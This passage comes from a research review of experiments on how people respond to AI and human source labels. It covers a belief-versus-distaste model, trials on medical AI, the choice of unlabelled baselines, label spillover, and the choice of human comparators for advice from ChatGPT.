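| Breakup advice, quality | Human label | −0.31 | −8% | −0.26 |
| News article, accuracy | No label | −0.16 | −4% | −0.18 |
| True health posts, credibility | No label | −0.21 | −5% | – |
| False health posts, credibility | No label | +0.71 | +18% | – |
| Poems, quality | Named poet | −0.81 | −14% | – |
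| Short stories, average of four ratings | Human label | −0.20 | −3% | −0.14 |

Five of the six effects are negative. The three values of d are close to the average of −0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found across 440 comparisons, so for much of this material the studies disagree less than the mix of significant and non-significant results suggests. A study with 250 people will often miss a true effect of about −0.2, while a study with several thousand will almost always detect it. The results for the poems and the false health posts do differ from the rest.

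The poets' names are a more likely reason for the poems' large penalty than a general objection to AI in literature. The short stories are also literature, and their penalty is the smallest in the table. However, the estimate for the stories is imprecise, and poetry may be a special case.

The label lowered the credibility of true health posts by almost the same share of the scale as it lowered confidence in the British news article. The result for false posts stands out, but none of the other experiments in the table set out to include false claims. British readers might therefore respond to labelled rumours in the same way, although national differences are an obvious alternative explanation, and the researchers point to more favourable attitudes towards AI in China.

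The difference between volunteers and representative samples seems less important. The label effect was −0.26 among the volunteers who read the breakup advice and −0.18 in the British national sample. That gap could just as well come from the icons on every page, or from comparing the AI label with a human label instead of with no label.

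## How much participants are told about each source

Participants who see only a label such as "algorithm" or "expert" have to guess how accurate the source is. A label effect may therefore reflect their beliefs about accuracy, which can be reasonable even if wrong, rather than a dislike of algorithms.

These guesses can favour either source. The psychologist Hal Arkes, cited by Pezzo and Beckstead, suggested that people given no accuracy figures probably assume computers are less accurate than humans. But in the 2015 airline task, people who had never seen the model forecast expected it to do much better than they would themselves. If experiments only label the source, the same person could look averse to algorithms in one experiment and appreciative of them in another.

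Political scientists have the same problem with surveys. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling an imaginary country a democracy also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Adding details to the scenario helps, but Dafoe and colleagues found that it mainly equalizes beliefs about those details and closely related ones. By the same logic, telling patients that a doctor and an AI are equally accurate should equalize their beliefs about accuracy, but they might still think the doctor would take more care.

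### Belief and distaste in one equation

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) separates beliefs about a source from dislike of it, using a model adapted from research on gender discrimination. An evaluator judges a piece of work labelled as coming from a human (H) or an algorithm (A). The evaluator has a prior belief about the average ability of each source (μH or μA), then sees a signal of the work's quality (s), such as how convincing an answer sounds. The evaluator may also feel distaste for a source (cH or cA), which makes its work less appealing regardless of quality.

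How much the evaluator relies on the prior belief depends on precision, which is one divided by the variance. A precise signal contains little noise. If p is the precision of the prior belief and r the precision of the signal, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

expected quality = (p × μ + r × s) / (p + r)

The evaluator subtracts the distaste from the expected quality and approves the work if the result is at least zero. For the same work under the two labels, the results are:

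human label: (p × μH + r × s) / (p + r) − cH

algorithm label: (p × μA + r × s) / (p + r) − cA

The signal is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract the second from the first:

gap in favour of the human label = [p / (p + r)] × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

Suppose the evaluator believes that humans are better by 1 unit, the prior precision is 1 and there is no distaste. If the signal precision is also 1, the gap is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. If the signal precision rises to 9, the gap falls to 1/10 × 1 = 0.1, because the evaluator can judge the work's quality more accurately and relies less on the label. A distaste of 0.2 for the algorithm would add 0.2 to both gaps, making them 0.7 and 0.3.

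The gap therefore points to belief if it shrinks as the work becomes easier to judge, and to distaste if it stays the same. If it shrinks but levels off above zero, both are present. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because a belief that algorithms are better could cancel out a distaste for them.

The equation describes how highly an evaluator values the work, but Antoniou's participants could only call an answer correct or incorrect. A small distaste changes that judgment only if the answer was already near the cutoff between the two. Clearer signals usually leave fewer answers near the cutoff, so a distaste of constant size could change fewer judgments as the work becomes easier to judge.

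### An experiment with economists and chatbots

Antoniou tested the model in a preregistered experiment with 349 people in the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether each of five answers to multiple-choice questions about economics was correct, and earned £0.50 for each correct judgement. One group read that the answers came from academic economists, another that they came from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a smaller control group read nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same five answers, three correct and two wrong.

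Half of the participants got "objective" questions, such as one about the price of apples after a new 24% tax. The other half got "subjective" ones, such as whether limits on rent increases would ease a housing crisis. Antoniou expected answers to the objective questions to be easier to judge, so if people believed economists were more able than chatbots, the human label should have helped more on the subjective questions.

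The outcome was net votes, the number of answers a participant called correct minus the number called incorrect, which runs from −5 to 5.

| | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes, economists | −0.59 | 0.94 |
| Net votes, chatbots | −0.47 | 0.68 |
| Net votes, no label | −1.63 | 0.33 |
| Economists minus chatbots (95% confidence interval) | −0.12 (−0.87 to 0.63) | 0.26 (−0.38 to 0.90) |
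| Correct judgements out of 5, both labelled groups | 2.28 | 3.47 |

Neither gap between economists and chatbots is significant. On the objective questions, however, both labels raised net votes by more than 1 compared with no label, so participants did not simply ignore the labels. They seem to have treated the two labels as about equally good reasons to believe an answer.

The last row of the table undermines the attempt to separate belief from distaste. People judged 2.28 out of 5 answers correctly on the objective questions, below the 2.5 expected from guessing, and did much better on the subjective ones. The supposedly clear signals on the objective questions were either less informative or misleading, so comparing the two sets can't show what happens when work becomes easier to judge. Antoniou attributes the higher approval of subjective answers to greater uncertainty, but that doesn't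 explain why people judged them more accurately.

The null result is also less precise than it sounds. Antoniou reports that the two labels were statistically equivalent, meaning that the difference was reliably smaller than 1.5 net votes. Changing one verdict from incorrect to correct adds 2 net votes, so this margin is three-quarters of one verdict out of five. On the subjective questions, it corresponds to a large effect (a Cohen's d of about 0.8). The interval for those questions runs from about 0.2 in favour of the chatbots to 0.5 in favour of the economists, which includes the average aversion of 0.21 in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis. Antoniou also acknowledges that power was limited, at about 52% for an effect of 0.34.

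Paying people for correct judgements also makes distaste for chatbots harder to detect. Someone who detests chatbots still earns £0.50 by admitting that a chatbot is right, and doesn't have to use the chatbot or depend on it afterwards. The task is still a reasonable test of whether people believe that economists are more accurate. Antoniou checked whether belief and distaste had cancelled out by comparing the labels on two questions where most people agreed that the answer was correct. Average net votes were 1.13 for economists and 1.24 for chatbots, but the payment weakens this check too. Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people hand over a decision and could regret the outcome.

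Participants also did not say how accurate they thought economists and chatbots were. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that a researcher who doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs will misread them as distaste. This error is easy to make in an experiment with source labels, because the researcher knows that the advice is identical under both labels and the participants don't. Bohren and colleagues examine several remedies, including asking people what they believe and giving them accurate information.

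### Equal and unequal accuracy in medicine

Researchers studying medical AI have told participants how accurate each source is. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports experiments in which people were reluctant to use care provided by AI. In many of these experiments, participants read that the human and the AI performed equally well.

Studies 3A to 3C varied accuracy. Participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. Provider X was always human, and provider Y was either another human or an AI. Y performed as well as X, slightly better or much better. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, with scores above 4 favoring Y.

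The 2019 paper concluded that participants resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better than the human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that this was true only when the two performed equally well. They calculated a lower 95% confidence limit for each average in which the AI was better:

| Service | AI slightly better (lower limit) | AI much better (lower limit) |
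|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

All six limits are above 4, so people preferred the better AI to the worse human, and this pattern is consistent across all three services. However, the calculation assumes groups of equal size, and the limit for a slightly better screening AI is only just above the midpoint.

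The original team replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020). They said their claim was that people prefer a human when everything else is equal, and that better performance or a lower price can outweigh this preference. They conceded that a few of their sentences could be read as saying that people always reject medical AI, but said they had never claimed this. In Studies 3A to 3C, people's preference for a superior provider over a human was weaker when the superior provider was an AI than when it was an equally good second human.

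Each side is right about the comparison it made, but the comparisons were different. Comparing an average with the midpoint shows which provider people would choose, while the effect of the label shows up when the AI is compared with a human of the same accuracy. In these studies, the label still counted against the AI, but a large enough advantage in accuracy outweighed it.

The size of the advantage the AI needs is less clear. In Study 4, participants chose between providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature affected a provider's appeal. The average estimates were −29.78 for being automated, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Longoni and colleagues conclude that provider type mattered most, followed closely by accuracy.

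That ranking depends on the range of accuracy the researchers chose, which was only 6 percentage points. Accuracy would probably have mattered more if some providers had been right 60% of the time. Pezzo and Beckstead add that each participant saw only 7 of the 18 possible combinations, which rules out a direct comparison between a more accurate AI and a less accurate human. Participants' preferences also varied widely. The standard deviation for provider type was 52.23, so if the individual values followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the AI.

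Even when participants are told that both sources are equally accurate, they may resist the AI because they doubt its accuracy in their own case, rather than because they dislike it. Longoni and colleagues attribute the remaining resistance largely to a worry that AI will overlook what is unique about a patient. Pezzo and Beckstead point out that someone with this worry may accept that an AI is right 90% of the time for other people but doubt that the figure applies to them.

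Two other experiments in the series support this interpretation. Participants showed no reluctance when the AI tailored its care to their own condition, or when a human oversaw its decisions. Someone who simply disliked machines would have less reason to change their mind after learning that the care was tailored. The oversight result is harder to interpret, because human oversight reassures people about errors but also puts a person back in charge.

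The medical studies also help show how people react when they learn that an algorithm is imperfect without watching it fail, which the 2015 experiments left open. People who are told that a source is 87% accurate know that it is sometimes wrong. The participants in Studies 3A to 3C knew this about the AI and still preferred it when it was more accurate than the human. Knowing that an algorithm makes errors is evidently not enough to make most people reject it, at least when they also know that the human makes more and the choice is hypothetical.

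### Matching facts about both sources

People may guess more than accuracy from a label. "Algorithm" may suggest a system that acts automatically, and "expert" someone whose advice they can ignore. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, therefore gave people matching information about benefits and control in three preregistered experiments. The abstract reports 841 participants in total, but the three samples described in the paper add up to 631.

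In Study 1, 211 people imagined choosing between a human expert and an algorithm to help them invest a tenth of their monthly income. Each option offered a return of either 3% or 21%, and either invested the money automatically or left the final decision to the participant. Each person saw one of the 16 possible scenarios and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The expert and the algorithm had the same mix of offers across the scenarios, so an average of 4 would mean no overall preference.

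The average was 3.75, which did not differ significantly from 4 (p = 0.127). Schaap and colleagues take this as little evidence of either aversion or appreciation. The promised return affected the average far more than who managed the money. The average was 6.20 when only the algorithm offered 21% and 1.78 when only the expert did.

But the test behind that p-value was not a sensitive one. It treated all differences between people's answers as noise, including the large swings that the researchers created by promising some people 3% and others 21%. The published analysis also reports how much answers varied among people who saw the same scenario. Using that figure instead gives a narrower interval for each study:

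| Experiment | Participants | Average choice | Published p-value | Approximate 95% interval, same-scenario variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: imagined investment | 211 | 3.75 | 0.127 | 3.52 to 3.98 |
| Study 2: investment of £1 | 210 | 4.09 | 0.525 | 3.88 to 4.30 |
| Study 3: imagined dating service | 210 | 3.50 | 0.001 | 3.29 to 3.71 |

On this calculation, Study 1 shows a slight preference for the expert (p ≈ 0.03). The averages for scenarios with equal returns are consistent with this, at 3.38 when both offered 3% and 3.64 when both offered 21%. Study 2, in which the researchers gave people £1 to invest, is better evidence of no preference, because its interval rules out a preference of more than about 0.3 points in either direction.

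In Study 3, participants chose whether a human expert or an algorithm should find them a date. Each had an accuracy of 75% or 95%, and again either made the decision or left it to the participant. People clearly preferred the human. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 95% moved the average choice by 1.30 points, so if the effect is linear, about 8 extra percentage points would have offset the half-point lean towards the human. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm's choice moved the average by 1.70 points. In the investment studies, this control had either a small effect or no detectable effect.

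These results suggest that labels without further information exaggerate aversion when they lead people to expect less control or worse results from an algorithm, but they don't prove it, because Schaap and colleagues had no group that saw the labels alone. The study materials may also have drawn attention away from the label. Just before choosing, participants saw a summary table that listed the type of assistance beside the expected benefit, and differences as large as 3% versus 21% are hard to overlook.

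The preference for a human matchmaker could come from distaste for algorithms or from an unstated belief. The meaning of a 95% accurate match is less clear than that of a 21% return, and people may think that a human and an algorithm would measure a match's accuracy differently.

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice with and without accuracy figures. The advice came from an algorithm, a human expert or a system that combined the two. Stating the accuracy increased people's use of advice from every source, and they relied more on the more accurate sources, whatever their type.

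Expectations alone had less effect. People expected the combined system to be the most accurate, yet they used its advice no more than the others'. They may not have been confident enough in that expectation to act on it, or something else about the system may have put them off. Researchers therefore can't assume that people will use a source more because they expect it to be more accurate.

### Describing how an algorithm works

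Researchers can also explain an algorithm's method without saying how accurate it is. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025), participants played the head of a toy company who must forecast sales. They received one estimate from a product manager and another from a data scientist who used an algorithm. After deciding, they divided 100% between the two estimates to report how much weight they had given each.

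In the second of two experiments, 90 people made four such forecasts. At the low information level, they read only that the data scientist had developed an algorithm. The medium level briefly explained how it worked, and the detailed level added examples and summaries. Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 47% at the low level, 60% at the medium level and 59% at the detailed level. The weight at the low level was significantly lower than at either of the others.

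Pinzger suggests that reliance rises with information up to a point and then falls, but the evidence supports only the rise. Reliance was 1.4 percentage points lower at the detailed level than at the medium level, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −11 to 8. When Pinzger calculated the weights from the forecasts instead of from what people reported, the detailed level was slightly higher (59.1% against 58.9%).

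The first experiment found no benefit from disclosure. Among the 196 people who passed the attention checks, the weight was 57% with an explanation and 56% without one. Pinzger partly blames an opening exercise that was meant to put people in an analytic or intuitive frame of mind but apparently failed. Participants who got no explanation were also told that the algorithm drew on data from several sources, which is slightly more than those at the low level were told in the later experiment. That may have been enough to reassure them, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

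An explanation might increase reliance for several reasons. In the first experiment, participants learned that the algorithm classified news articles and social media posts as positive or negative to help predict sales. This suggests that the algorithm uses information the product manager doesn't have, so participants may reasonably have inferred that it was more accurate. They may also have felt more at ease with a method they understood, or taken a long description as a hint that the researcher wanted them to use the algorithm. This last possibility is an experimenter demand effect, which *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) discusses as a potential problem whenever researchers give participants information.

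Only the description of the algorithm changed between the information levels. At the low level, people gave the algorithm and the product manager roughly equal weight, but at the medium level they favoured the algorithm. A researcher who had run only one of these versions could have reported either no preference or algorithm appreciation, depending on the version.

To keep the comparison fair, researchers would need to explain the human's method in as much detail as the algorithm's, which may be hard. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because they can't see how it reaches a decision, and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors do. Participants who see only a human label therefore seem likely to think they already know how the human decides. Describing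 only the algorithm might correct this imbalance or overcorrect it, and researchers can find out only by asking participants how well they think they understand each source.

### What each information level can identify

The right information level depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how readers will react to the words "generated by AI" on a website should test those words alone, because readers will see nothing else. The result will combine belief and distaste, as it would on the website. Explaining a label effect takes more information or more questions:

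| What participants learn or report | What a label effect can reflect |
|---|---|
| Source label only | Beliefs about accuracy, other beliefs and distaste, all mixed together |
| Label and a description of the method | The same mixture, with beliefs changed by an unknown amount |
| Label and equal accuracy for both sources | Distaste, beliefs about other features, and doubts about whether the figure applies |
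| Equal accuracy, and participants report the accuracy they expect in their own case | Distaste and beliefs about other features, if the reported expectations are equal |
| Label and several levels of accuracy for each source | How much extra accuracy offsets the label, whatever the reason for its effect |

In Antoniou's equation, telling participants that the two sources are equally accurate makes μH and μA equal, if they believe it. The belief term is then zero at any signal precision, so the researcher doesn't have to find easy and hard questions that work as intended.

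An experiment could measure both belief and distaste by randomly assigning participants to see either bare labels or labels that state the same accuracy for both sources. Suppose the algorithm label lowers ratings by 0.30 points when no accuracy is stated and by 0.10 when the stated accuracy is equal. Beliefs about accuracy would then account for about 0.20 points. The remaining 0.10 would be an upper limit on distaste only if participants' other beliefs also counted against the algorithm. If they thought the algorithm was less biased, for instance, that belief could offset some of their distaste, which could then be larger than 0.10.

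## What the algorithm condition is compared with

Suppose readers rate a text 0.5 points lower when it is labeled as written by an AI than when it is labeled as written by a person. They may have lowered their ratings because they thought an AI wrote it, or raised them because they thought a person did. Researchers can't tell which from an experiment with only these two labels, because it measures only the difference between the two ratings.

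A third group that reads the same text without a label provides another baseline. The gap then splits into two parts:

human label − AI label = (human label − no label) + (no label − AI label)

The first part is a bonus for humans and the second is a penalty for AI. The distinction matters to a website that has to label its AI-written articles. If there is a penalty, readers will think less of those articles once they are labelled. If there is only a bonus, readers will rate the AI-written articles the same as before and rate articles with a human label higher.

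### Splitting the gap

In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States judged comments on news stories. Each person read 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalisation. Four groups were each told a different source for the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. The control group was told nothing about the source. At the end, everyone rated the commenter on eight adjectives, including "friendly" and "competent", and the researchers averaged the ratings into an overall evaluation.

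The first row of the table covers the 415 participants who correctly identified their label. The second row adds the unlabelled group from the short-fiction experiment by Todasco and Cesare. A negative penalty means people rated the AI-labelled material above the unlabelled material.

| Rating | Human label | AI label | No label | Bonus for humans | Penalty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter, overall evaluation (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.14 | 3.02 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
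| Short stories, average of four ratings (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.52 | 4.37 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

If Nahar and colleagues had tested only the two labelled groups, they would have found a gap of 0.76 points and could easily have called it a penalty for AI. Compared with no label, the human label raised the evaluation by 0.80 points among all 505 participants (95% confidence interval roughly 0.57 to 1.03), while the AI label made no clear difference (0.04 points, −0.19 to 0.27). The second interval does not rule out a penalty of about 0.2 standard deviations, the average aversion in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for a bonus from the human label than against a small penalty from the AI label.

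The human label made fallacious comments seem more logical. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their logic 3.35 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 without a label. Ratings of the sound comments did not differ significantly between groups, so the label did not make people better judges of the arguments. People who read that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

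Word order in the mixed labels also mattered. Fallacious comments scored 3.37 when labeled "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 when labeled "AI with human assistance". Participants took the first label to mean a person's ideas polished by AI, and the second to mean an AI's ideas corrected by a person. Using one of these labels as the algorithm condition would have produced almost no difference from the human label, while using the other would have produced a large difference.

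The gap in overall evaluation between the human and AI labels is about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly four times the average in the meta-analysis. The effects may be this large because all participants read in the introduction that the study was about deceptive arguments. The control group may have started out suspicious, and the human label may have reassured people who would otherwise have stayed on their guard. An experiment without that warning might find a smaller bonus for the human label.

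The short-fiction results are much less certain. Todasco and Cesare had predicted that unlabelled stories would score between those labelled as human and those labelled as AI, but they scored lowest. None of the differences is significant (p = 0.27 across all three groups). Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval is about −0.05 to 0.75 points for the human-label bonus, and about −0.29 to 0.59 for the effect of the AI label compared with no label. The results are consistent with a bonus for the human label, a modest penalty for the AI label, or no effect of either.

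### What people assume when there is no label

People who see no label can still form a view about who wrote a text. Suppose a share q of them assume that the author is human, the rest assume an AI, and these assumptions affect ratings as much as labels would. Then:

no label = q × human label + (1 − q) × AI label

The bonus for humans is then (1 − q) times the gap between the scores under the two labels, and the penalty for AI is q times that gap, where q is the share of unlabelled readers who assume a human author. Suppose the text scores 4.0 under the human label and 3.0 under the AI label. If 90% of unlabelled readers assume a human author, it will score 3.9 without a label, which looks like an AI penalty of 0.9 and a human bonus of only 0.1. If just 10% do, it will score 3.1, which looks like a human bonus of 0.9. The difference comes entirely from readers' guesses about the author,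 since their attitudes to humans and AI are the same in both cases.

This may explain why the British news experiment found a penalty for AI and the fallacy experiment did not. Wang and colleagues' unlabelled article looked like a BBC page, so most readers presumably assumed that a journalist wrote it. The comments in the fallacy experiment were written by people using AI, and some participants found them polished or generic enough to suspect a machine. If most of the control group suspected AI, its ratings should be close to those of the AI-label group, and they were. The apparent bonus for humans could then equally be a penalty for AI that the control group applied without seeing a label.

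To rule this out, researchers need to know what share of the control group suspected AI. Nahar and colleagues did ask participants how they thought the comments had been written, and sorted the answers into themes. People treated typos, emotional language and a conversational tone as signs of a human, and smooth or repetitive writing as a sign of AI. Some relied on these signs even when the label contradicted them, so a label doesn't fully determine what people believe either.

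The short-fiction experiment indirectly measures readers' guesses about who wrote the story. Readers who saw no label estimated on average that it had taken 75 minutes to write, compared with 148 minutes under the human label and 6 under the AI label. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long estimates. If the unlabelled group was a mixture of people who assumed a human and people who assumed an AI, and each made estimates like those of the corresponding labelled group, about 78% of them assumed a human.

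Unlabelled stories should then have scored about 4.68, close to the human-labelled ones, but they scored 4.37. The shortfall could be due to chance, or leaving out the author could itself affect ratings. If readers simply assumed either a human or an AI author, the average rating could not fall below the averages for both labels except by chance.

Todasco and Cesare removed the whole author line from the unlabelled stories, while the other two groups saw a named author with a relevant skill. Any such credit may make a story seem more like finished work. Antoniou's experiment supports this, since people approved of more answers when the label named either economists or chatbots than when there was no label. Todasco and Cesare mention "Author: Anonymous" as a more neutral alternative, which would keep the author line but might make readers wonder why the author wanted to stay anonymous.

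People also say they dislike missing labels. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rank the five kinds of source, 461 of 505 put "no source disclosure" last, below AI, and some explained that they found undisclosed sources suspicious. But listing that option draws attention to a missing label, which readers of an ordinary comment might never notice, so the ranking doesn't show that the control group was suspicious while rating the comments.

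### When other items carry labels

In a within-participant design, labels on some items can make the unlabelled ones seem more credible, which changes the baseline during the experiment. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026, ICWSM) tested this experimentally in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*.

Researchers showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images were labeled, as "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For each post, participants judged whether the event in the image had really happened. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

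The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.091 points, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093. The effect of the "AI-generated" label is not evidence of aversion, because knowing that an image is AI-made helps people judge whether the event happened. For example, an AI-made image of a boxer holding a flag is poor evidence that he held one.

Seeing labels on some images raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019 points (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect. For authentic photographs the increase was 0.024, which made people slightly more accurate. For unlabelled AI images, where greater belief would be harmful, the estimated increase was 0.011 and not significant. The difference between the two kinds of image was not significant either, so the experiment can't show whether labels make people more likely to believe AI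 images that a platform fails to label.

Comparing labelled and unlabelled items seen by the same people therefore exaggerates the effect of the label. With the overall estimate, the gap would be about 0.11 instead of 0.09. In the Chinese experiment with health posts, where people saw both kinds side by side, a spillover of this size would be about 0.08 points on the scale from 1 to 5, more than a third of the 0.21-point gap between labelled and unlabelled true posts.

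However, the spillover, at 0.057 standard deviations, is too small to explain every difference between designs. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average aversion was 0.19 larger in within-participant experiments than in between-participant ones. Including a group that sees no labels, as the German experiment did, removes the problem and lets researchers measure it.

### A preference for humans

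Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, argues that the term "algorithm aversion" misidentifies the cause. He accepts that people sometimes choose a human over an algorithm even when this leaves them worse off. But he attributes the choice to biases in how people evaluate themselves and others, and expects it in a narrower range of situations, such as those that threaten someone's identity. That would fit the clinicians who resisted Meehl's formulas, since their professional standing depended on their own judgement.

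If Morewedge is right, changing the human should change people's preference, even if the algorithm stays the same. Logg and colleagues found this in Experiment 3, where fewer people chose the algorithm over their own estimate than over a stranger's. A human label should also raise ratings above a suitable baseline, while an AI label should leave them close to it.

Zhang and Gosline tested the second prediction in 2023 with advertisements and campaign messages. The texts came from four sources: professionals at a consulting firm, ChatGPT-4, professionals working from a ChatGPT-4 draft, and ChatGPT-4 working from a professional's draft. Each of the 1,203 participants rated texts from only one source. One group knew nothing about the sources, a second knew the four possibilities but not which applied, and a third knew from accurate labels exactly how the texts had been produced.

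According to a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023), people who didn't know the source preferred texts that AI had written or edited to those that humans had written or edited. The gap narrowed when people knew the source, which the brief attributes mainly to human favouritism. Knowing the source raised ratings of the purely human texts but did not significantly change ratings of the other three kinds.

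The group that knew only what the four possible sources were is a better baseline than an ordinary unlabelled group. Its members still had to guess who wrote each text, but they were guessing among sources the researchers had chosen. The human texts also did better with a label than they did in this group.

The evidence for a bonus is stronger than the evidence against a penalty. The experiment had three information levels and four kinds of text, so each combination had only about 100 participants. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed an AI penalty of 0.2.

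The human label described the writers as experts from one of the world's best consulting firms, so it gave readers more information than "human", as the poets' names did in the poetry experiment. Zhang and Gosline doubt that this praise caused the bonus, because people in the middle group read the same description and did not give higher ratings. But those people couldn't tell which texts the experts had written, so the praise couldn't lead them to rate those texts higher.

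Readers may also rate an advertisement higher when it is labeled as a consultant's because they believe consultants write better advertisements than ChatGPT, which need not be a bias. Comparing labels with a baseline shows which label changes the ratings but not why, so Morewedge's explanation needs separate evidence that people overrate humans.

### Peers and experts

Researchers who compare an algorithm with a person also have to decide what kind of person to use. Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised 2026) tried two kinds with the same task in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* In a judge-advisor system, students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles in Japanese and estimated what percentage of each article a human, rather than the language model GPT-2, had written.

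The first sessions, in 2023 and 2024, compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from other students. In 2025, the researchers added advice from linguists and from students in the earlier sessions, and repeated the ChatGPT condition.

| Source of advice | Sessions | Participants | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 45 | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 42 | 0.326 |
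| ChatGPT | 2025 | 42 | 0.505 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 0.322 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 44 | 0.551 |

In the 2025 sessions, people gave ChatGPT's advice 0.18 more weight than other students' advice and 0.05 less than linguists'. So even with the same advisor, task and year, a study could find algorithm appreciation or slight aversion, depending on which humans ChatGPT was compared with. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis shows a similar pattern, with aversion on average when the human was an expert and no aversion on average when the human was not an expert.

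The difference between ChatGPT and the linguists is the less certain of the two. It is significant (p = 0.013), but each person answered 30 times, and a test that treats answers from the same person as independent will exaggerate the evidence. The weight people gave to ChatGPT's advice also fell by 0.087 between the two sets of sessions, nearly twice the difference between ChatGPT and the linguists in 2025. If Fu and Hanaki had compared the linguists only with the earlier ChatGPT group, they would have concluded that people rely more on ChatGPT than on the linguists. They suggest that the weight fell because beliefs about AI detection changed. Whatever the cause, researchers who want to compare conditions need to run them at the same time and assign participants to them at random.

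The advice really came from the named sources, so its content differed as well as its label. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.60, advice from ChatGPT and from the students averaged 0.72, and advice from the linguists averaged 0.69. These differences are small, and people gave the linguists' advice more weight than the students' even though it was slightly less accurate. Still, the weights reflect what the advice said as well as who gave it, so they don't isolate the effect of the label.

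Fu and Hanaki call peers a conservative benchmark that avoids mixing up the source of advice with expertise. The human label implies no special skill, but the comparison avoids this problem less well, because "ChatGPT" suggests a system trained on huge amounts of text, and participants may have expected it to recognise machine-written articles better than another student could. The right comparator depends on the research question. A company that wants to know whether customers will accept a chatbot in place of its specialists should compare it with the specialists, while someone studying whether people treat algorithmic advice differently needs a human whom participants consider about as skilled as the algorithm.

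### A random device

Comparing an algorithm only with a person can't show whether people treat it like a person or like a machine. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, added a third source that has no skill or intentions. They recruited 900 people online and, as planned, dropped the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, which left 810.

Each participant saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group read that the sequences showed an AI model's predictions of share prices, and another read that they showed a person's predictions. The third group read that the sequences came from dice rolls, where a success meant beating a fixed but unknown number.

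The researchers paired each sequence with its mirror image, in which successes and failures were swapped. They then measured how much more often people counted on another success after a mostly successful sequence than after its mirror image. The difference was 0.608 for the human, 0.560 for the AI and 0.296 for the dice. People therefore responded to the AI's record much more like the human's than like the dice's.

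Herold and colleagues describe AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a mechanical device. Participants clearly reacted differently to AI than to dice, but it is unclear whether they reacted differently to AI than to humans. A comparison of participants' average reactions found no significant difference between AI and humans (p > 0.186), but a regression on all the individual answers did (p < 0.001). The regression allowed for differences in participants' general optimism but not in how strongly they reacted to past success, which can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

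The dice are also an odd standard for how people should treat a machine. The number to beat stayed the same throughout a sequence, so six successes out of eight suggest that it was low, and another success is then about 70% likely. People had good reason to expect success to continue, perhaps better reason than with share prices. Their weak reaction to the dice looks like the common mistake of expecting luck to even out. Late successes also made people less likely to count on another from the dice, but made little difference when the source was an AI or a person.

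At the end, participants chose whether their last sequence would come from an AI or a person. The dice group is a baseline because its members had seen neither an AI's record nor a person's. About 82% of them chose the AI, as did about 82% of those who had seen a person's record, but only 57% of those who had seen an AI's. If people had just wanted to try something new, those who had seen a person's record should have chosen the AI more often than the dice group did.

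Seeing an AI's mixed record seems to have made AI less attractive, while seeing the same record attributed to a person had no such effect on the choice. This resembles algorithm aversion in the strict sense, although the record may have disappointed people who expected an AI to do better. Participants also earned money for correctly guessing whether the next prediction would succeed, regardless of whether it did, so they could choose the AI without trusting it to be right.

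## Ratings, stated preferences and behaviour as outcomes

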